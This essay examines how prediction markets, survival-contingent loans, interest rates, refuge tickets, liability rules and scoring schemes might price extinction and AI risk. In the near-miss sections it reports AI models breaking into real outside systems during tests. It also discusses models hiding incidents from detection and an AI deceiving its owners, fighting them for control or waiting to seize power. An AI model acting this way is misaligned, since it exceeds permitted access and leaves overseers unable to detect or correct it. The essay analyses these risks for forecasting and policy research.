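Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, thinks the difficulty of collecting is not the main problem with betting on existential risks, which threaten to destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. Many of these would leave survivors or take some time to kill everyone, as a nuclear winter might. He argues in *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* that people are very irrational about such risks and that markets can do little to correct them. Someone who greatly overestimates a risk and bets accordingly will gradually lose all their money, while someone who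 underestimates it loses nothing until the disaster happens, and perhaps not even then.

If a disaster leaves everyone able to pay, traders who misjudge its probability in either direction lose money on average. Suppose the disaster has a 2 percent chance of happening each year, and a contract pays $1 if it does. Worried traders who buy at 12 cents lose an average of 10 cents a share. Complacent traders who sell at 1 cent keep the cent in 49 years out of 50 and lose 99 cents in the other, for an average loss of 1 cent a share.

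The worried traders lose money almost every year, so they soon have reason to reconsider. The complacent traders have about a two-thirds chance of going twenty years without a loss, and by then they may look like the most skilled people in the market. Anyone who knows the true odds could double her money on average by buying at 1 cent, but she would probably lose her stake year after year first and have to explain those losses to whoever lent her the money.

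Armstrong is therefore right about how slowly such a market would learn, but the price can be accurate before the complacent traders go broke if enough patient people bet against them. Patience is easier for someone who can spread bets over many risks. If she bet on fifty independent disasters, each with a 2 percent chance of happening in a given year, she could expect an average of one payment a year. Insurers cover storms and earthquakes in roughly this way. There are too few existential risks to do the same with them, and the payment might come just as the economy collapsed.

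Contracts on nuclear weapons give some indication of how people price a survivable catastrophe. AlienWP's *Polymarket pulls nuclear war betting markets after backlash* reports that Polymarket's contract on a detonation implied a chance of up to 19 percent in 2023, and that the 2025 contract traded near 12 percent. Every such contract settled at "no". These prices don't suggest that traders were complacent, and they may have been too high, as the prices of cheap contracts often are. But the results are very weak evidence of that, because there would have been about a 70 percent chance of two "no" results even if 19 and 12 percent had been exactly right.

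The imbalance Armstrong describes is complete for extinction. Traders who underestimate the risk never lose money, while a trader who estimates it correctly and buys at what should be a fair price loses her whole stake. Armstrong would prefer markets in survivable near misses, such as accidents with dangerous pathogens, because these happen often enough that traders would lose money by either underestimating or overestimating the risk.

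### Betting on a moratorium

The economists Tyler Cowen and Bryan Caplan have challenged people who expect AI to kill everyone to bet on it. One answer, proposed in 2026, is that such people should bet that policies that would make survival more likely will be adopted, such as a US moratorium on new AI data centres. They would then win money in the futures where they expect to be alive to spend it.

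Suppose Mia thinks there is a 20 percent chance of a moratorium by 2030. She puts the chance of extinction by then at 2 percent with a moratorium and 20 percent without one. Out of 1,000 possible futures, 200 have a moratorium, and humanity survives in 196 of them. The other 800 have no moratorium, and humanity survives in 640 of them. Mia can collect on a bet only in the 836 futures where humanity survives, and 196 of those, or 23.4 percent, have a moratorium. She should pay up to about 23 cents for a contract that pays $1 if there is a moratorium, even though she thinks the chance of a moratorium is only 20 percent.

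Someone who agrees with Mia about the politics but sees no danger in AI would sell her that contract for anything above 20 cents. Both would be happy to trade at 22 cents, and neither would be making a mistake. But anyone who read the price as a forecast would overestimate the chance of a moratorium. They could not infer the chance of extinction from it either, since 22 cents would also be the price if there were a 22 percent chance of a moratorium and no danger at all.

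*Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with* gives the general rule that a trader should pay no more for a contract on an event than the chance of that event given that humanity survives until the bet settles. This equals the ordinary chance of the event, multiplied by the chance of survival if the event happens and divided by the overall chance of survival. The market will therefore overstate the chance of events that make survival more likely and understate the chance of events that make it less likely.

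So far the effect is probably small, because most contracts settle within a year. The post's example is a 2025 contract on a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which would have disrupted the supply of advanced chips. Assuming a 3 percent chance that AI would cause extinction that year, falling to 0.2 percent if China invaded, a contract worth 9 cents should have cost about 9.3. The distortion grows with the risk of extinction. If that risk were 30 percent before the contract settled, and an invasion would remove it entirely, the price should rise to almost 13 cents.

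Timing also matters, because a danger affects a contract's price only if it could arrive before the contract pays out. The post imagines a button that launches every nuclear weapon three weeks after the president presses it. A contract on whether the president presses the button could pay out before any missiles flew, so the later danger would not affect its price. Similarly, the lives that an AI safety law might save in ten years don't affect the price of a contract on whether Congress will pass the law this year, though what the law's passage reveals about dangers in the meantime does.

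Even the direction of the bias can be hard to work out. A safety law might pass because politicians are being careful in general, which would make survival more likely, or because a reckless race to build AI has frightened them, which would make it less likely. A war over Taiwan might slow down AI but also start a nuclear exchange.

A moratorium also changes how much money is worth to traders, depending on what they want it for. If Mia wanted to spend her winnings on a long retirement, she would value them more with a moratorium. If she wanted to spend them on making AI safe, they might be worth most when a moratorium had narrowly failed and there was still work to do, and least when it had passed easily or was never close. A trader who expects rapid AI progress to make him very rich may have other reasons to bet on "no". The price combines these motives, so nobody can correct it for the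 chance of extinction without knowing who traded and why.

Betting on a policy may also affect its chances. If Mia bets $100 that a moratorium will pass, whoever takes the other side has $100 to gain from blocking it. Mia also can't spend that money campaigning for the moratorium until the bet settles.

### Extinction markets with play money

Manifold has many markets on extinction because anyone can create a question there, while real-money exchanges avoid them. Traders bet mana, the site's play money. Prices in these markets are often well above zero, although the argument at the start of this section implies that they should also be near zero, because nobody would be alive to enjoy a higher score.

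One reason is that traders have little incentive to bet "no". *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform*, by the pseudonymous creator of several Manifold markets on AI disasters, says that a trader who is sure humanity will survive can usually earn more mana, sooner, by betting on something else. Few people therefore bother to push the price down. Others may buy "yes" to express a belief or draw attention to the danger, and accept the loss. Scrooge McDuck says the resulting prices "trade more like opinion polls". A reader of Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets*, a list of such questions, called them mana-weighted polls. Unlike in an ordinary poll, one person with a lot of mana can outvote many others.

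The prices also contradict one another. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* compared Manifold markets in early 2025 and found one that gave AI a 13 percent chance of wiping out humanity before 2030 and a nearly identical one that gave it 5 percent. Another pair put the chance that an AI disaster would kill at least 10,000 people at 56 percent, and the chance that it would kill at least 1,000 at 55 percent. The second figure cannot be lower than the first, since any disaster that kills 10,000 people also kills 1,000. The creator of Manifold's *Will humanity go extinct before 2030?*, which covers extinction from any cause, noted that it was trading below a market on extinction from AI alone. Traders in an ordinary market could make a nearly certain profit by correcting errors like these, but here the profit was too small or too slow to attract anyone, and some of the markets had fewer than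 fifteen traders.

Yudkowsky's market, the one at 13 percent, has an unusual rule meant to get around the payout problem. Manifold will cancel the market in 2027 and return everyone's mana. Until then, traders who buy "yes" and sell at a higher price can use the profit for other bets. This gives people a reason to buy "yes", but they are betting on how other traders' opinions will change, and nobody's mana ever depends on whether humanity survives to 2030. Yudkowsky's question may also have attracted people who already shared his views, which could explain the higher price just as well as the rule does.

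*Probability of AI-caused disaster* suggests paying attention to changes in such prices, because a large change implies that something important has happened. That may be true of a market with hundreds of active traders, but it isn't true of Manifold's *If AI wipes out humanity, which organization(s) will be primarily responsible*, which is on Kendiukhov's list. OpenAI stood at 24 percent when eight people had traded and at 48 percent after a ninth joined.

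## Which assets could carry information about extinction before it happens?

To produce a better price than Manifold's, traders would need an asset that rewards them while they are still alive for being right about extinction. The simplest candidate is a loan, in which someone who expects the world to end borrows money now and repays it with interest if the world survives.

### Loans that only survivors repay

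Bryan Caplan made a loan like this to Eliezer Yudkowsky in January 2017. Caplan paid $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI that nobody controls has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface.

In general, the borrower receives $1 now and repays $R after T years if the world survives. Suppose that if she were sure of surviving, she would want a return of r a year, after inflation, to wait for her money. A dollar now is then worth (1 + r)^T dollars later. If she puts the chance of doom at p, she expects to repay (1 − p)R, so she breaks even when

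(1 − p)R = (1 + r)^T, or p = 1 − (1 + r)^T / R.

In the 2017 bet, R is 2 and T is 13. The value of p depends heavily on the return. At a return of 2 percent, (1.02)^13 is about 1.29, so p is 1 − 1.29/2, or 35 percent.

| Yearly return after inflation | Chance of doom by 2030 at which the borrower breaks even |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 5.5% | About 0% |

Yudkowsky's bet with Caplan does not show that he put the chance of doom above 35 percent. He explained in the comments that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, while Caplan seemed to win every bet. He half-jokingly wanted to use Caplan's luck to save the world, and said this bet did not necessarily represent a strong view. The sum was also too small to show much about his beliefs.

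Caplan's view of doom should hardly affect the terms he accepts. If the world ended, the $100 would be just as useless in a bank. If he survives, he gains as long as the loan pays more than his other investments. Doubling his money in 13 years takes a return of about 5.5 percent a year, so he described the deal as primarily a bet that real (after-inflation) interest rates would stay below that. If many lenders like him competed to lend to Yudkowsky, they would push R down to the ordinary market return, whatever they thought about AI.

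The economist Scott Sumner asked how this differed from any other loan, since nobody would have to repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. A believer in doom who can borrow from a bank at 2 percent above inflation should do that instead of paying Caplan 5.5 percent. The terms of a doom loan therefore show the borrower's beliefs only if she has no cheaper way to borrow.

They also depend on whether the lender expects her to pay. If Caplan could earn 2 percent elsewhere, he would need at least a 65 percent chance of being repaid if the world survived for the loan to be worthwhile. One reader suspected that Yudkowsky's credit risk was connected to his belief in doom. Someone who expects the world to end has less reason to save money for 2030.

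Greg Colbourn, who is very worried about AI, made a larger bet in 2024. A donor who put the annual risk of extinction at one in ten million gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, he owes €20,000 plus inflation, either to the donor or to an organisation of the donor's choice. Assuming a 5 percent return, Colbourn breaks even if the chance of doom is about 40 percent. He put the chance slightly below 50 percent, so the bet fits his stated beliefs.

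Critics still thought he had a bad deal because the bet costs him about 21 percent a year above inflation, while he could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10 percent. He would then owe roughly €14,200 instead of €20,000. Colbourn answered that banks would not lend to him because his income was small and irregular, and that a loan against cryptocurrency could go wrong if the price crashed. He also wanted to show publicly that he meant what he said, which is a sensible reason to bet but means he paid partly for publicity.

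Colbourn offered to bet up to about €250,000 but struggled to guarantee payment. He had heard that a contract secured on his house probably wouldn't be enforceable. He could place the money with a third party, but someone who expects extinction and locks up €20,000 to receive €10,000 has less to spend beforehand than if she had made no bet. Security that satisfies the lender removes the borrower's reason for borrowing, so large doom loans are likely to remain rare.

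### Interest rates

If every loan is partly a bet on survival, ordinary interest rates might already contain some information about extinction. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that they should. People have little reason to save if they expect to be dead in ten years, or if they expect AI to make them rich. In either case, borrowers have to offer higher rates to attract lenders.

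In a simple model of this kind, the real interest rate is

r = ρ + m + γg,

where ρ is impatience, m is the annual chance of extinction, g is the growth rate of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If impatience is 1 percent, γ is 1 and growth is 2 percent, the rate is 3 percent when there is no danger. Adding a 5 percent annual chance of extinction raises it to 8 percent. But so does raising growth from 2 percent to 7 percent with no danger at all. A high rate could therefore be a sign of either catastrophe or prosperity. Share prices are even harder to interpret, because doom should lower them and growth might raise them.

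Long-term real rates were low when Chow and colleagues first made the argument, so they concluded in their original post that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly wrong. They defined transformative AI as AI that either raises world growth above 30 percent a year or causes extinction. To support the link between real rates and growth, they used inflation-protected bonds from four countries and surveys of expected inflation from 89. For the link with extinction, they relied on earlier research on how mortality affects saving.

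Rates have risen since. Basil Halperin, one of the three, said in March 2026 that the 30-year real rate was 2.75 percent, the highest in more than twenty years. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), he added that this was still nowhere near what it would be if investors shared San Francisco's expectations about AI. In September, the US Treasury sold ten-year inflation-protected bonds at a real yield of 2.653 percent, the highest at such a sale since 2008, according to the Chinese finance site Jinrongjie (2026). A bond's yield is the annual return to a buyer who holds it until it pays out.

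The rise has more ordinary explanations than fear of extinction. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) connects higher real rates to heavy borrowing by governments and AI companies. According to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026), strategists at the bank ING attribute about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly because investors expect faster growth, and think inflation and government deficits matter more.

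Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied how yields moved around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when leading companies released major AI models. Long-term yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks, whereas Chow and colleagues' argument suggests that yields should rise when AI progress looks faster than expected. The fall was concentrated around 17 releases when Metaculus users moved their expected date for general AI closer.

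*Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) found a similar pattern in estimates of the natural rate, the real short-term rate that would prevail once temporary shocks to the economy had passed. These estimates have risen by about one percentage point since 2020, but they fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points over the three-day periods around AI news. This result is not fully independent of the earlier one, because Christensen and Rudebusch followed the earlier research in choosing their AI dates.

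In a simple model, Andrews and Farboodi calculate that yields could have fallen because investors came to think an extreme outcome was less likely. The average release would have had to lower investors' estimate of the annual chance of either extinction or unlimited abundance by about 0.1 percentage points, or nearly 3 points over all 30 releases. It would be strange if news of faster AI progress had made investors that much less worried about extinction, or less hopeful of abundance.

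They also test whether extinction could be the whole explanation by comparing an ordinary Treasury bond with an inflation-protected one that pays out on the same date. Both would be worthless after extinction, so if only the chance of extinction changed, their prices would change in the same proportion, leaving the ratio between them unchanged. Around the AI releases, the ratio moved for long-term bonds, so investors must also have changed their minds about futures in which people survive.

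Several explanations for the fall don't involve extinction. In a model by Caleb Maresca, AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets, while those who rely on safe bonds expect to be poorer and so save more. The interest rate on safe bonds falls to nearly zero even though growth rises from 2 to 11 percent, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (Kung, Lustig and Paron, 2026) suggests that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. Andrews and Farboodi found little sign of this in the cost of insuring against a US default.

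People may also not respond to the prospect of extinction as the simple model assumes. Someone who thinks extinction is likely might still plan for the futures in which she survives, because her savings matter only in those. Fox points out that most people who fail to save for retirement are just bad at planning ahead, so low saving is weak evidence of what they expect.

A trader who thinks the market underestimates the risk of extinction can bet that long-term rates will rise. If the 30-year real rate rose from 2.75 to 3.75 percent, a bond making a single payment in 30 years would lose about a quarter of its value, and she could profit by selling it short beforehand. But even if she is right about the risk, she profits only if other investors come to agree with her early enough for her to spend the money.

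### Tickets to a shelter

Hanson proposed trading tickets to a refuge, because they would still be useful in a disaster. *Refuge Markets* describes a shelter, perhaps in a mine, with years of food and power. Its permanent population would include about forty hunter-gatherers or subsistence farmers and ten technicians. Another thirty places would go to amateurs, who could buy tickets for particular dates.

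The price of a refuge ticket would rise with the danger, but it would also depend on interest rates and how rich people were. In his blog post *Compare Refuge, Resort*, Hanson therefore pairs each refuge with a resort that is about as comfortable but offers little protection. He imagines a cheap airport hotel with a shelter dug beneath it. A $2 million shelter could hold 36 people for four years, at less than $14,000 per person per year. Observers would watch how many resort tickets traders exchange for one refuge ticket.

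Suppose each ticket is worth $100 if there is no disaster. In a disaster, the refuge ticket is worth $50,000 and the resort ticket is worth nothing. If the chance of a disaster is 1 percent, the refuge ticket is worth 0.99 × $100 + 0.01 × $50,000, or $599. The resort ticket is worth $99, so the ratio is about 6. If the chance is 2 percent, the ratio is about 11. If everyone became twice as rich and paid twice as much for everything, both prices would double and the ratio would not change.

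The ratio depends partly on how much people would pay for a place in a refuge during a disaster, so it isn't a probability. It is more useful for comparing policies. Hanson's example is a geo-engineering programme, a large-scale attempt to alter the climate. One set of tickets would be valid only if the programme had begun by a certain date, and another only if it had not. A lower ratio with the programme than without it would suggest that the programme made serious disasters less likely.

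Some ticket holders might not reach the refuge in time, so Hanson suggests selling several tickets for each place, ranked by priority. He is less worried that the staff might refuse to let people in. As long as they might honour the tickets, the comparison between policies still works unless one policy makes refusal more likely than the other. He also thinks the tickets would avoid gambling laws because they are for a real service.

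None of this helps with a disaster that also kills people inside the refuge. If AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone everywhere, both tickets lose 10 percent of their value and the ratio stays the same. The ratio could even fall when the overall danger rises. For example, if a policy used powerful AI to cut the risk of a deadly pandemic from 2 percent to 1 percent, but added a 10 percent chance that the AI kills everyone, the ratio would fall from 11 to 6 and the policy would look much safer.

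Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, recognises a similar limit on refuges themselves. Refuges make sense if some people could survive a disaster that killed most others, because a few extra survivors might then save the species. He assumes that about a hundred people living near one another would be enough. If everyone is about equally vulnerable, there is almost no chance that the number of survivors will be close to a hundred, so it is better to prevent the disaster. This would probably be the case with an AI that could search for survivors and was determined to kill them. Refuge tickets might still carry information about an AI-assisted pandemic or a nuclear war that AI helped to start.

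### Counting near misses

Armstrong's near misses are easier to bet on because people survive them and they happen fairly often. His examples in *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* include large meteors passing between the Earth and the Moon, conventional wars involving nuclear powers, and accidents with nuclear or biological materials. A contract might pay $1 for every serious accident at a high-security laboratory next year.

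The price would forecast the number of accidents. To convert that into a chance of extinction, someone has to estimate how likely each accident is to cause extinction, and the market can't test that estimate. If traders expect 20 accidents next year and each has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing extinction, the risk is about 0.2 percent. If each has a one-in-a-million chance, the risk is about 0.002 percent.

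Hanson's 2007 chapter shows how widely such estimates can differ. For many kinds of disaster, the chance of an event more severe than s seems to be ks^−α, where k and α are constants. A lower α means that huge events are less rare compared with small ones. Hanson cites estimates of α of 0.41 for deaths in wars and 1.4 for deaths in terrorist attacks. An event that kills eight billion people is 8,000 times as severe as one that kills a million. If the formula held at that scale, the larger event would be about 40 times rarer than the smaller one for wars and nearly 300,000 times rarer for terrorist attacks.

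Hanson acknowledges that nobody knows whether the formula holds that far. In his example based on wars, the annual chance of an event that kills everyone is about one in a thousand if people are equally vulnerable, and less than one in three million if some are much harder to kill than others. There is no comparable record of AI disasters from which to estimate α.

There are now some events to count. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the setup had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. CNN and The Indian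 Express reported that Meta and Google had also confirmed break-ins by their models during tests.

These incidents meet Armstrong's main requirements, since everyone survived them and several happened within months. Traders could bet on the number of incidents per thousand tests in 2027, which would be a better measure than the total because the total partly depends on how many tests companies run. Someone independent would have to count the incidents. If the contracts settled on voluntary reports, a company could lower the official number by not reporting incidents, and its employees could bet on what it was about to disclose.

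Even an honest count of break-ins would depend on more than how reckless the models are. Better network settings might prevent most break-ins without making the models any less reckless. That would improve testing, but it would be a poor reason to think a more capable model would be safe outside a test.

A harder problem is that models could conceal incidents. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four incidents, which is one reason they are easy to count. A model that could hide a break-in would be more dangerous but might not add to the count. The count could therefore fall because models had become safer or because they had become better at avoiding detection. This is much less of a worry with laboratory accidents, because a virus does not change its behaviour in response to inspection.

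A market in break-ins could still be useful, because a sharp rise in the expected rate per test would be a good reason to investigate, and traders might notice a problem before regulators did. A fall in the rate would be much weaker evidence of safety.

### Making small harms expensive

Liability law could use the same kind of events to change what AI companies do. In *Foom Liability*, another post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson considers "foom", a scenario in which an AI system improves itself extremely fast, changes its values, hides this from its owners and eventually kills everyone. He doubts this will happen soon, but wants a policy that would help a lot if the risk were high and cost little if it were low.

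No court could punish a company after extinction. But Hanson thinks that such a specific disaster would probably have many near misses, such as an AI that tries to hide its plans and fails, or one that escapes its owners but isn't capable enough to do much damage. He would make companies pay heavily for harm in those cases, and more heavily the closer the case came to the full scenario. His formula for damages is

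D = (M + H) × F^N.

H is the harm to the victims, and M and F are numbers that lawmakers choose, with M above 0 and F above 1. N is how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm:

- the AI was improving itself
- it acted as an agent
- it could do a wide range of tasks
- it deliberately deceived people
- its owners monitored it negligently
- its values changed greatly
- it fought its owners for control of itself
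- it stole property that did not belong to its owners

Suppose M is $1 million, F is 3, and an AI system does $4 million of damage. If none of the conditions applies, the company owes $5 million. If three apply, it owes 27 times as much, or $135 million. If all eight apply, it owes about $33 billion.

Liability would be strict, so the company would pay even if it had been careful. Courts already treat dynamite and pet tigers this way, because it is hard to say how much care is enough. Hanson would also make companies buy liability insurance, since the damages could exceed everything they own. The premium would then reflect how frequent and how severe the insurer expected near misses to be. According to Hanson, Yudkowsky said he could see the plan helping if governments enforced it worldwide.

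The right penalty also depends on the unknown ratio of near misses to extinctions. If lawmakers valued each of eight billion lives at $10 million, extinction would cost $80 quadrillion, not counting future generations. If there were a million near misses for every extinction, the company should pay $80 billion for each near miss. If there were a thousand, it should pay $80 trillion, which no company or insurer could afford. Lawmakers would have to choose F without knowing which penalty was closer to correct, so the premium would reflect their choice as well as the danger.

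Another limit of the plan, as Hanson has explained, is that a near miss counts only if someone suffers a harm that the company had a duty to prevent. If an AI copied itself to an outside computer and its owners shut it down before it did any damage, there might be nobody who could sue, even though this could be a more important warning than a costly but ordinary accident.

A more serious objection is that the smaller harms may never happen. An AI that planned to take over would have good reason to behave well until it was likely to succeed, and Hanson's own scenario includes owners who notice nothing until it is too late. He could reply that AI systems will vary, and that some will act too early or hide their plans badly. The break-ins of 2026 make it more plausible that reckless systems will cause visible trouble first, but they are much weaker evidence about patient ones. If a dangerous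 system harmed no one while it waited, its owner would pay no more in damages than the owner of a safe one, and an insurer that relied only on past claims would charge both owners the same premium.

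## Can forecasts be rewarded when the outcome can never be checked?

Even if a dangerous AI system gave no warning, someone could still reward forecasters by comparing their answers with another judgment instead of with the event. That judgment might come from experts who examine the question later, or from a second group of forecasters working separately. In one experiment, forecasters earned more the better they predicted what a researcher would conclude about a claim after about 45 minutes of work. They didn't know which claims she would examine, so they had a reason to try hard on all of them.

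Such a scheme works only if the best way to predict the judgment is to work out the truth.

### An official estimate of the danger

Hanson's own fix for futarchy relies on a later judgment of this kind. It would add official estimates of past dangers to the welfare measure. National welfare would then be an average of the welfare people actually had and the welfare they would have had under each type of destruction, weighted by those estimates.

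The policy described earlier raises survivors' welfare from 0.50 to 0.52 but also raises the chance of extinction from 1 percent to 10 percent. If legislators assign extinction a welfare of zero and a commission later estimates both risks correctly, published welfare is 0.468 with the policy and 0.495 without it. Traders are paid according to this published figure, which now includes the risk of extinction, so the market rejects the policy.

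The result depends on what traders expect the commission to report. Here the commission always reports a 1 percent risk without the policy, and the option with the higher price is chosen.

| Risk the commission will report for the policy | Welfare with the policy | Welfare without it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.468 | 0.495 | Rejected |
| 5% | 0.494 | 0.495 | Rejected |
| 2% | 0.510 | 0.495 | Approved |
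| 0% | 0.520 | 0.495 | Approved |

Legislators would still decide how bad extinction is. If they scored it at −1 because of the people who would never be born, the policy's welfare would fall to 0.368, while the status quo's would fall only to 0.485.

The commission's harder problem is hindsight, which can mislead even a rational panel. Suppose that before a company switches on a new AI system, the evidence is evenly split between the system being certain to kill everyone and being harmless. A fair estimate of the risk at that point is 50 percent. But anyone alive to write the official estimate would know that the system was harmless, and so would put the risk at zero. Traders who foresaw this would price the system as perfectly safe. The commission would therefore have to estimate the risk that was reasonable to expect given the evidence available before the system was switched on.

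The creator of one play-money market plans to poll experts in 2100, including philosophers, superforecasters, AI specialists and superintelligences. They will say what probability it was correct to assign in 2023 to smarter-than-human AI causing extinction, or something worse, before 2075. One trader expected the hindsight bias to be enormous. Another replied that people have managed to estimate the risk of the Cuban Missile Crisis without much of it. That is somewhat reassuring, but historians can study how close that crisis came to war, whereas a dangerous AI system that happened not to act might leave no such record. Any superintelligences polled would also be judging how dangerous systems like themselves had been.

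A government could avoid hindsight by having the commission write its estimates every year, before anyone knew the outcome. But nobody could ever show that the commission was wrong, so its members would have little reason to work hard. Ministers who had approved a risky policy would also want a low estimate. Hanson's plan to take the median of several agencies' estimates would protect against one corrupt agency, but not against pressure on all of them.

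### Predicting another panel

The estimators need a reward for accuracy that doesn't depend on the outcome. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes one. An organiser recruits people with good forecasting records, divides them into two groups that cannot communicate, and pays each person based on how close their forecast is to the other group's median. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains the result as a Schelling point, an answer people settle on without talking because each expects the others to choose it. If everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, that point should be the most accurate answer.

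Rewarding forecasters for agreeing with each other could fail if they avoid the work of forecasting. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie must each say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. Each outcome is stable, because nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if Anna always does the modelling, and Bob and Charlie know that at least one of the three will, only the third outcome is stable. This assumes that everyone who does the modelling arrives at the same answer, which is doubtful for the most disputed questions.

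In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions with checkable answers. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups and asked them to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, the oil price and the temperature in New York. One group competed for $100 prizes for accuracy. Another competed for the same prizes by trying to match the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters. The third was told that winners would be chosen at random.

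Scores were scaled so that the lottery group's average was 0, with lower scores being better. The median score was −0.53 for people rewarded for accuracy, −0.52 for those rewarded for matching the panel, and −0.34 for the lottery group. On a second measure, which also took account of how wide a range of outcomes each person thought possible, rewarding people for matching the panel worked slightly worse than rewarding them for accuracy (−0.51 against −0.61).

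This is good evidence that people will work about as hard to predict a skilled panel's forecasts as to predict real outcomes. It is weaker evidence about questions whose answers nobody can check, because the superforecasters on the panel were competing for prizes based on real outcomes. On a question about extinction, each group could only try to predict the other's forecasts.

The researchers' other study came closer to that situation. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen highly accurate forecasters estimated US deaths from COVID-19 with no new policy and under each of 13 policies or bundles of policies. Their bonuses depended on how well they matched the other team's median. The organisers told them to assume that the government adopted each policy at once and that nothing else changed. This avoids a problem with conditional prices, which could make a mask mandate look deadly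 because governments adopt it when many people are dying. The teams had no contact, but the correlation between their rankings of the policies was 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement.

The forecasters could be wrong even when they agreed. Their median forecast for Covid-19 deaths in 2021 was about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 Americans had died of it by the end of September that year. They ranked a three-week stay-at-home order as the most effective single policy. Several later studies found only weak evidence that such orders worked, though most real orders were less strict. Their low ranking of bans on gatherings of more than 50 people matched a later European study, which also found these bans among the least effective measures. In an anonymous survey, 7 of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact beliefs, with an average difference of about 15 percent.

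Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose having two teams forecast dangers such as engineered pandemics and AI, and scoring each team on how well it predicts the other's forecasts. The teams would estimate the chance of a catastrophe with and without a policy, and would learn their scores within days. The researchers call this a "silver standard" and accept that teams may agree because they share a misconception. They would therefore pair long-range questions with short-term ones that events will settle. This would identify people who are good at short-term questions, but nobody could confirm that they were also good at long-range ones.

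The method also works badly if each team knows the other's leanings. A forecaster who knows that the other team is mostly AI sceptics can skip the research and write down the sceptics' usual number. An organiser could instead ask forecasters to predict the view of each school of thought separately, as other researchers have suggested for four schools of opinion on China. For AI, that might give one estimate for the sceptics and a much higher one for those worried about AI. Someone would still have to decide how much weight each estimate gets in the welfare measure.

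### A market that settles on its last forecast

Reciprocal scoring requires someone to choose the panels. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market that pays traders according to a later trader's forecast. For a yes-or-no question, it works like this:

1. Traders arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts and enters a probability once.
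2. After each forecast, the program closes the market with a small fixed probability. If this is 0.2 percent, the market will collect 500 forecasts on average.
3. The last forecast becomes the reference, which takes the place of the outcome.
4. The program gives the last 50 traders, say, a flat fee. It pays everyone else according to how much closer they moved the forecast to the reference.

If a trader changes the forecast from p to q and the last forecast is r, her payment is proportional to

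r ln(q/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

Suppose the program multiplies this by $100, and she raises the forecast from 10 percent to 20 percent. She earns $12.55 if the last forecast is 30 percent and loses $3.67 if it is 10 percent. The same market could trade contracts. A "yes" contract would pay 30 cents if the last forecast is 30 percent, whereas on an ordinary exchange it would pay a dollar or nothing.

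The last trader has seen every earlier forecast and adds her own evidence, so her forecast should be the best informed and a reasonable substitute for the truth. Because the market closes at random, nobody knows who will be last. With these numbers, the program has about a 90 percent chance of scoring any given trader's forecast, so each trader has a reason to forecast carefully.

The gap of 50 traders prevents a trader from gaining much by exaggerating her forecast. If the next trader were the reference, her exaggeration could pull that trader's forecast along with it. She would have a reason to exaggerate because the formula rewards agreement near 0 or 100 percent more than agreement near the middle. But if 50 people with independent evidence trade in between, their evidence will remove most of the exaggeration's effect.

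The size of the gap depends on how much each trader knows. Srinivasan and colleagues derive a limit on how far a trader can expect the last forecast to differ from her own belief. This limit shrinks by a fixed fraction for each trader in between. Under one set of assumptions, 50 traders bring the limit down to about one percentage point if that fraction is 10 percent. If each trader knows so little that the fraction is 1 percent, it takes more than 500.

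They prove that honesty is then an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can expect to gain by lying if everyone else is honest. The proof requires traders to be rational and indifferent to risk. Different evidence must lead a trader to different forecasts, so that others can infer the evidence from the forecast. Everyone must have at least a little evidence of their own, and it must be independent of everyone else's, given the true answer. Traders must also share a common prior, meaning that they would all give the same probability before seeing any private evidence.

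Traders could also agree to repeat the current forecast, but then nobody would improve it and the scored traders would earn nothing, so honest reporting pays better. These are mathematical results, and Srinivasan and colleagues call for experiments to see whether real traders behave this way. Tests of earlier schemes that paid people for matching their peers had mixed results.

### When traders don't share a starting point

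The assumptions about evidence and priors fit the dispute over AI risk poorly. Traders who have all read the same papers do not have independent evidence. People who have argued about AI for years and know one another's arguments still give very different probabilities. The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that rational people who share a prior cannot continue to disagree once their conclusions are common knowledge. So either the people arguing about AI started from different priors, or they are not reasoning as the model requires.

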